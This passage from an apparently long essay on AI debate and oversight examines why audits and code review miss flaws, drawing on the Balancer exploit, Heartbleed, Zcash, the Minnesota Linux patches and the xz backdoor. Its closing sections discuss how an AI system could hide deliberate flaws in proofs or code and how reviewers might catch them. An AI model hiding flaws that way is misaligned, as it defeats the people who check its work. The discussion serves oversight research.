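DL News' *Balancer suffers $128m smart contract exploit despite multiple audits* named four firms that had audited the software. Balancer lists eleven reports by those firms, but only three cover the family of pools that failed. The other eight cover different components or pools that didn't have the flaw.

Brener and colleagues date the flaw to 16 July 2021. Until then, the software had multiplied amounts only by exact powers of ten, so it had no fractions to drop. According to a comment in the code, there was no rounding error unless somebody replaced the function that supplied the multipliers. The developers then replaced that function in several new types of pool to include exchange rates. The rounding was safe with the old multipliers and the new multipliers were correct, but using that rounding with the new multipliers caused the error,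 much as combining Kempe's two colour swaps did.

OpenZeppelin's second audit ran from 23 August to 10 September 2021, while the developers were still adding new pools to the same codebase. Those pools were outside its scope.

#### The finding with "undetermined severity"

Trail of Bits reported the rounding behaviour behind the Balancer hack in October 2021, as finding TOB-BALANCER-004. According to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*, the auditors couldn't determine whether the rounding was exploitable in the pools they were reviewing, so they gave it "undetermined severity". They recommended fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, to test the direction of every rounding operation.

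In September 2022, Trail of Bits reviewed the Composable Stable Pools, the type of pool that attackers later emptied. The review explicitly excluded Stable Math, the library involved in a vulnerability the company had reported in 2021. Trail of Bits now says the attackers used that same vulnerability.

The auditors had located the flawed step four years before the theft, but nobody established how much it mattered. In the reservoir example, the mayor dismissed the evaporation error because it was small on any one day. The auditors were more careful, since they left the question open and suggested a way to answer it. But a developer can't tell from a label such as "undetermined" whether to stop a release.

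Severity ratings can also mislead when an attacker controls the conditions. Auditors often base them on both how much harm a flaw could do and how likely that harm is. OpenZeppelin's *Balancer Contracts Audit*, which reviewed an earlier generation of the software, rated a similar rounding problem as low severity but noted that exploiting it could be profitable "under extreme conditions". In 2025 the attackers created those conditions by emptying the pools.

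Trail of Bits also says that the industry didn't regard rounding as a major risk in 2021. The firm had rated Balancer's handling of arithmetic "Moderate", but would now rate code without a comprehensive rounding strategy "Weak".

#### Proofs of properties that were too weak

The third relevant audit, by the company Certora, also dates from September 2022 and included machine-checked proofs. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the company proved two properties:

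- Users' shares never add up to more than the total number of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool.

The invented attack above violates neither. The shares always add up, and the attacker pays something for every share, but the price is far too low. Certora identified two other properties that would have exposed the flaw:

- Exchanging one token for another and back never leaves a user with more than at the start.
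- No operation reduces the value of a share.

The second property fails in the invented example as soon as the share price drops below one coin. Without reading the code, a reviewer judging only the list of proved properties could have asked whether those properties ruled out a falling share price. But the missing property is much easier to think of after the theft. Certora adds that it had simplified the Stable Math functions to make the proofs manageable, a simplification that can hide small rounding errors.

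### The warnings in 2023 and 2024

In August 2023, an outside researcher reported a closely related rounding flaw in Balancer's Linear Pools, which Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* describes. Much as in the 2025 attack, an attacker could borrow shares, reduce the pool to almost nothing, make repeated small trades, and repay the shares cheaply. Balancer paid the researcher a $1 million bounty and warned users to withdraw their money. Attackers began exploiting the flaw five days after the warning and took more than $2.12 million, according to BlockSec.

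Immunefi published a short program that demonstrated the theft of 320,891 DAI (each meant to be worth one dollar) with no starting capital. A reviewer can easily judge how serious a flaw is by running such a program and seeing how much money is taken. When an AI critic objects to a line of code, a demonstration like this would be far more useful than a severity rating. The lack of a demonstration proves little, though, because the auditors in 2021 had no working attack either.

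Trail of Bits reports that attackers completely drained Hundred Finance through a rounding flaw in 2023, and that the same flaw led to one of the largest thefts of 2024, at Sonne Finance.

#### An audit that listed the earlier flaws

Berachain, a blockchain company, used a modified copy of Balancer's code for its exchange, BEX. In autumn 2024 it hired three reviewers through the audit network Spearbit. Their report, *Bera Bex Security Review* (0xIcingdeath, Xiaoming90 and colleagues, 2024), lists Balancer's past problems, including two in which incorrect rounding had affected Composable Stable Pools.

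The reviewers spent about three weeks on the code and reported ten issues, none above low severity. In one, they advised Berachain to document Balancer's old flaws and make sure it had dealt with them. In another, on an unrelated subject, they quoted code that calls the scaling function. The rounding flaw was still there a year later, when attackers took $12.4 million from BEX. CertiK reports, however, that a friendly trader intercepted about $12 million and promised to return it.

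In effect, this was a guided check that failed. The reviewers knew what kind of flaw had occurred and in which type of pool, but they had a large codebase to examine. They may also have assumed that Balancer had already fixed the old flaws. The report doesn't show whether any of them checked the rounding direction in each trade.

The same report recommends that Berachain's power to pause its pools last for years rather than Balancer's original three months. This would limit the damage from a flaw nobody had found. Balancer itself had called the three-month limit "hopelessly naive" because people had found serious flaws about two years after launch.

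### How much did the attackers take?

Published figures for the Balancer theft range from about $113 million to $130 million, mostly because they count different things:

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) | About $128 million | First-day estimate by the security firm Cyvers |
| Whale Alert's *Balancer pins $116.6M multi-chain exploit on rounding bug in swap "upscale" function* (2025) | $116.6 million | Four blockchains, reported with Balancer's preliminary findings |
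| CertiK | About $113 million | Balancer alone, with another $16.2 million from BEX and a second copy, Beets |
| AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* | $121.1 million | Balancer's later post-mortem |

Balancer lost about $120 million, and the two copies lost about $16 million. These figures are approximate because the prices of the stolen tokens changed.

The recovery figures also need correcting. AMBCrypto reports that Balancer and others "protected or recovered" $45.7 million, but this seems to include $19.3 million that the attackers never took because Balancer paused some pools in time. Without it, the recovered amount is about $26 million, close to the $28 million in The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds*. The attackers would then have kept about $95 million, rather than AMBCrypto's $75.4 million.

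### Heartbleed and Zcash

Reviewers missed the Heartbleed bug, a simple flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encryption. At the end of 2011, a developer added a "heartbeat" feature, in which one computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other returns the message to show that the connection still works. The new code did not check that the stated length matched the actual length. If somebody sent a single byte but claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned that byte and almost 64,000 more from its memory, which could include passwords and secret keys.

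One other OpenSSL developer reviewed the code and approved it. The flaw became public in April 2014, after Neel Mehta at Google and engineers at the security company Codenomicon found it independently. Anyone who saw the oversized request could confirm the problem at once, so a pointer to the flaw would have been enough. The flaw was a missing input check, a type that the Chromium OS reviewers rarely caught.

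The Zcash flaw was in the mathematics behind the code. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that lets people prove a payment is valid without revealing who paid or how much. It relied on a method from a 2014 cryptography paper. The method's setup procedure published some values that should have stayed secret. Someone who understood the mistake could have used those values to forge proofs and create unlimited counterfeit coins.

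The paper had no complete security proof of its own and relied on its method's similarity to an earlier one. In the philosopher Don Fallis's terms, this was an untraversed gap, and it contained the flaw. Another specialist had found a different error in the paper in 2015 without noticing this one. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found the flaw in March 2018. The company kept it secret, removed it in an upgrade that October and announced it in February 2019, saying it had seen no evidence of counterfeiting.

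Gabizon's objection was much harder to judge than the Heartbleed one, because it required understanding how the published values affected the proof system. Checking the software against the paper would not have helped, since the paper was wrong.

| Flaw | How long it stood | Who had looked | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Over 2 years | The author and one reviewer before release | Two independent searches |
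| Zcash | About 4 years | The paper's authors, a specialist who found another error, and the company's cryptographers | One of the company's own cryptographers |
| Balancer's Linear Pools | About 20 months after launch | At least one audit firm | An outsider who earned a bounty |
| Balancer's Composable Stable Pools | Over 4 years from the first version of the flaw | Two audit firms, in three reviews of this family | Theft |
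| The copy of Balancer at BEX | About a year after its audit | Three reviewers, in addition to Balancer's auditors | Theft |

Heartbleed had the fewest reviewers of these five flaws but wasn't the longest-lived. The cases show that a long list of audits can be weak evidence about a particular line of code. For example, two of Balancer's three relevant reviews either excluded the library involved or proved properties that didn't depend on the rounding. But these are only five cases, chosen because they became famous, so they don't show that extra reviewers are useless.

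### What audits catch

Audits that prevent thefts rarely get post-mortems, so a collection of failures makes auditors look worse than they are. Brener and colleagues say that OpenZeppelin has found more than 700 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities before release. The company has an interest in reporting a high number, and some of the flaws might never have led to a loss, but even a small share of them could have been very expensive.

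Trail of Bits spent six weeks reviewing the next version of Balancer, and its report, *Balancer v3* (2024), lists 21 issues. Three were of high severity, and each could have let an attacker drain the Vault, the contract that holds the tokens. Two more were of undetermined severity. Both Trail of Bits and Certora later confirmed that this version didn't contain the 2025 rounding flaw.

None of these figures gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the auditors missed. Two teams could produce a rough estimate by auditing the same code independently. Suppose the first team finds ten flaws and the second finds eight, including four of the first team's ten. This suggests that the second team finds about 40% of all flaws. If its eight are 40% of the total, the code has about 20 flaws, six of which neither team found. The true number would probably be higher, because teams tend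 to miss the same difficult flaws.

Other specialists can find some flaws that auditors miss. Three firms audited Balancer V2's Vault in 2021. Balancer says three outsiders found another flaw in it and described it accurately, in separate reports in March, August and October 2023.

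## Flaws hidden on purpose

The flaws in Balancer's rounding code, OpenSSL's heartbeat feature and Kempe's proof were accidental. A debate judge, however, may face an author who chose where to put the flaw. The little evidence on that situation consists of two exercises with voting software, three bad changes that researchers sent to Linux developers, and one real attack.

### Two exercises with voting software

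Ka-Ping Yee wrote Pvote, a voting machine program of about 460 lines, to be as secure and easy to verify as possible. He and David Wagner then inserted bugs and asked reviewers to look for them. Wagner says, in a post reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), that they told the reviewers a particular 100-line region contained at least one bug. A reviewer could read 100 lines in half an hour, but might need the rest of the program to understand them.

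Yee and Wagner also warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. But to save time, they promised to answer truthfully when asked about facts that the reviewers could have checked mechanically or against an independent source, such as how the programming language behaves. A similar rule would suit debate, because the judge could then focus on the claims that no machine can check. The software that marked genuine quotations in the New York University debates served much the same purpose.

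Wagner wrote the post as a puzzle for readers and left out how the reviewers had done, so it is more useful as an example of how to design such a test than as evidence of how well reviewers find bugs. The test was also easier for reviewers than one set by a determined author would be, because Yee had designed the whole program to be clear and the bug was an afterthought.

Students in a graduate security course at Rice University did a similar exercise in 2003. Each pair of students had two weeks to rig a voting program of about 2,000 lines without making the changes obvious, then one week to audit the versions that two other pairs had rigged. They couldn't compare those versions with the original, though they remembered it from their own work.

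Two pairs audited each version. About two thirds of the hidden flaws were found by both pairs, and all but one were found by at least one pair, so an average pair found roughly 80%. That is high for a search through 2,000 lines, but the auditors knew the clean program well and knew that somebody had tampered with it. The course also banned drastic changes, such as rewriting a major part of the program.

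Some pairs of auditors found a flaw but misjudged its effect. One flaw could remove a candidate from the final count, but the auditors who noticed the altered code didn't work that out. A bug in the flaw may have confused them.

### Bad patches for Linux

In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers secretly tested whether developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would accept deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes). In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explain that they didn't ask permission because the developers would then have been "on the lookout".

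The researchers sent five patches under two false names. According to an article from the Linux news site LWN, which destinyland quotes in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the results were:

| Patches | What they contained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary bug fix, sent from the wrong account by mistake | Not part of the test |
| 1 | A failed attempt to insert a bug | The patch was valid |
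| 3 | Real bugs | Developers accepted none |

The developers didn't always reject the three bad patches because of the bugs. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the Linux Foundation's advisory board found none of the buggy code in the main version of Linux and concluded that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. Ignoring a patch keeps its flaw out but doesn't show that anybody saw it.

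Three patches are also far too few to estimate how often developers accept such patches. Even if the three had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 71%.

#### What happened when developers expected deceit

In April 2021, another Minnesota researcher sent a buggy patch that came from an experimental bug-finding tool. LWN recounts that one developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after that. Two weeks later, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, mistook the patch for another deliberate test.

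Kroah-Hartman then proposed to undo 190 of the university's earlier patches. Other developers reviewed them and found most acceptable. By the end of April, they still planned to undo 42, by LWN's count. If the other 148 were sound, 78% of the initial objections were false alarms. Kroah-Hartman had objected to the patches because of who sent them, so this figure doesn't measure how well he judges code.

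The full re-review covered 435 patches. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and 25 had problems that later changes had already fixed. So at least 64 faulty patches (15% of the total), all from people trying to improve Linux, had passed the original review.

The 39 unfixed problems suggest that developers who expect deceit find flaws that ordinary review misses. But more developers than usual also took part. The board thanked 85 of them, according to a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). Nobody had a comparable group re-review the same patches without suspicion, so the extra effort may explain much of what they found.

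We also can't tell from these patches whether deliberate flaws are easier to catch than honest ones. Although 64 honest flaws got through and three deliberate ones didn't, the 64 come from a list of accepted patches, and nobody counted how many honest but faulty patches the original reviewers had turned away.

### The xz backdoor

In early 2024 somebody added a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer) to xz, a widely used set of file-compression tools. The backdoor affected SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two compromised releases to late February and 9 March.

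Andres Freund exposed the backdoor on 29 March. He had noticed logins using too much processor time, along with errors from a program that checks how software uses memory (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund, 2024). In his measurements, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the compromised version and 0.3 seconds without it. He wasn't reviewing the code, and he describes himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer.

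The slow login was a sign that something was wrong, but it didn't identify the cause. Freund found the cause by recording what the computer did with the backdoor active and inactive, then looking for the point where the two runs diverged. This worked because he could run the program as often as he liked. A critic with a counterexample can trace a false line in a proof in a similar way.

The first memory errors had appeared on 24 February, 34 days before his report. The second release tried to work around them, and the person responsible discussed the workarounds with other developers. An honest maintainer would have done the same, so the errors didn't look suspicious by themselves. An author's good explanation for something odd is therefore weaker evidence if the author may be dishonest.

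Freund reported the backdoor before most Linux systems had adopted the compromised releases, which prevented most of the possible damage. Part of the backdoor was outside the code that people would normally read, so a reviewer could have approved every line they read and still missed it. The case therefore doesn't show that reviewers fail to recognise a malicious line when they look at it.

### Does intent make a flaw harder to find?

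Kernel developers and other LWN readers argued about this after the Minnesota affair. dsommers (2021), in *An update on the UMN affair*, worried about patches that look reasonable individually but together create a security hole. Al Viro, a kernel developer, replied by asking what difference malicious intent makes, and wanted evidence that a deliberately bad patch has any feature that an innocent bad patch lacks. He thought it would be more useful to study the causes of careless review, with proper statistics and a decent amount of data.

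LWN similarly argued in its own article that without more careful review, Linux would keep acquiring bugs, and it would hardly matter whether they were deliberate. PengZheng (2021), commenting on the article, objected that deliberate flaws could be much harder to find.

Both sides are partly right. A reviewer is as likely to recognise a fault written by a saboteur as the same fault written in the same place by an honest author. But a saboteur chooses which flaws to plant. In the earlier example, each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an easy flaw and a 10% chance of catching a hard one. An honest author makes both kinds equally often, while a saboteur prefers the hard ones.

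| Independent reviewers | Honest author | Saboteur who picks a hard flaw 80% of the time | Saboteur who always picks a hard flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 59% | 35% | 19% |
| 5 | 70% | 53% | 41% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every column. A detection rate measured on honest mistakes could therefore be several times higher than the rate for flaws hidden by a saboteur.

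A saboteur can also put the flaw in a part that looks routine, which referees rarely read closely. If a reviewer does find it, the saboteur can plausibly call it a mistake. In the Minnesota affair, an experienced developer couldn't tell a patch with an honest mistake from one with a deliberate flaw.

#### What works against the saboteur

Unlike an honest mistake, a deliberate flaw has to do a particular kind of harm and stay hidden, and each requirement gives the saboteur another way to fail. Saboteurs also make mistakes. One of the four Minnesota attempts to insert a bug didn't work, a bug may have affected the Rice students' attempt to remove a candidate, and the xz backdoor caused crashes on some computers.

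In software, a harmful flaw must also change what the program does under some conditions. Testing may then reveal it even if nobody understands the code, as the slow logins did. But a saboteur who knows the tests can prepare for them. Yee and Wagner deliberately chose a bug that would survive the standard pre-election test, in which officials cast some ballots and check that the machine counts them correctly. Tests that the saboteur can't predict would be a better defence.

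This protection is much weaker for proofs, because a bad proof of a true theorem, such as Kempe's, may have no false consequences. If an AI system is rewarded for proving theorems that are probably true, testing the conclusions won't expose its bad proofs. A proof assistant would, if somebody has formalised the argument.

Reviewers can also change how they read. When Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues told reviewers to look for security problems, they found far more flaws, though the study didn't involve a saboteur. The Minnesota researchers evidently expected suspicion to matter too, since they kept their test secret.

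Expecting deceit has drawbacks. Linux developers depend on volunteers, so they can't treat every newcomer as an attacker, and 85 people can't re-review everything. A reviewer who suspects every step will also raise more false alarms, as the strict AI checkers did. A judge in a debate can be more suspicious because there is only one step to examine and nobody to offend.

A saboteur's flaws are probably harder to find than honest mistakes when the reviewer has no guide and the author knows how the reviewer works. The argument for this is strong, since a saboteur can choose flaws the reviewer is likely to miss, but there is almost no evidence of how large the effect is. The Rice students found most of one another's flaws, but that result comes from one class and one small program. Known cases are also a biased sample, because the public hears only about saboteurs who failed or confessed.

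### When an AI writes the whole argument

All these saboteurs started from existing code. Yee's reviewers read a program designed to be clear, the Rice students remembered the original, and kernel developers could compare each patch with code they already had. An AI system that writes an entire proof also chooses the definitions, the order of the steps and which steps to explain, and reviewers have no clean version to compare it with.

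A long proof or codebase gives an AI more places to hide a flaw and more ways to make a sound objection hard to follow. The AI could spread an error over several definitions so that no single step looks wrong. In an obfuscated argument, even an opposing AI can't find the flaw.

An AI system can also practise far more than a person can. The Minnesota researchers tried four times, while a model may submit millions of answers during training. If the mistakes that survive are mostly ones that reviewers tend to miss, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, those mistakes could resemble a saboteur's even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

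But AI developers have some advantages over the kernel maintainers. They can ask the same model for many versions of an argument and compare them, which maintainers would not normally ask of a volunteer. They can require a Lean proof where one is practical. They can also give the judge a second AI system that is as capable as the author and is rewarded for finding real flaws. None of the reviewers in these cases had such a system, so their results don't measure how much it would help.

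Researchers could adapt the Pvote design to test this. An AI system would practise against other reviewers, then write a complete program or proof around a flaw it chose. Experts would judge the suspect step with help from an opposing AI, without knowing whether its objection was correct. Some of the programs and proofs would have to be sound, because otherwise an expert told to expect deceit could score perfectly by rejecting everything.
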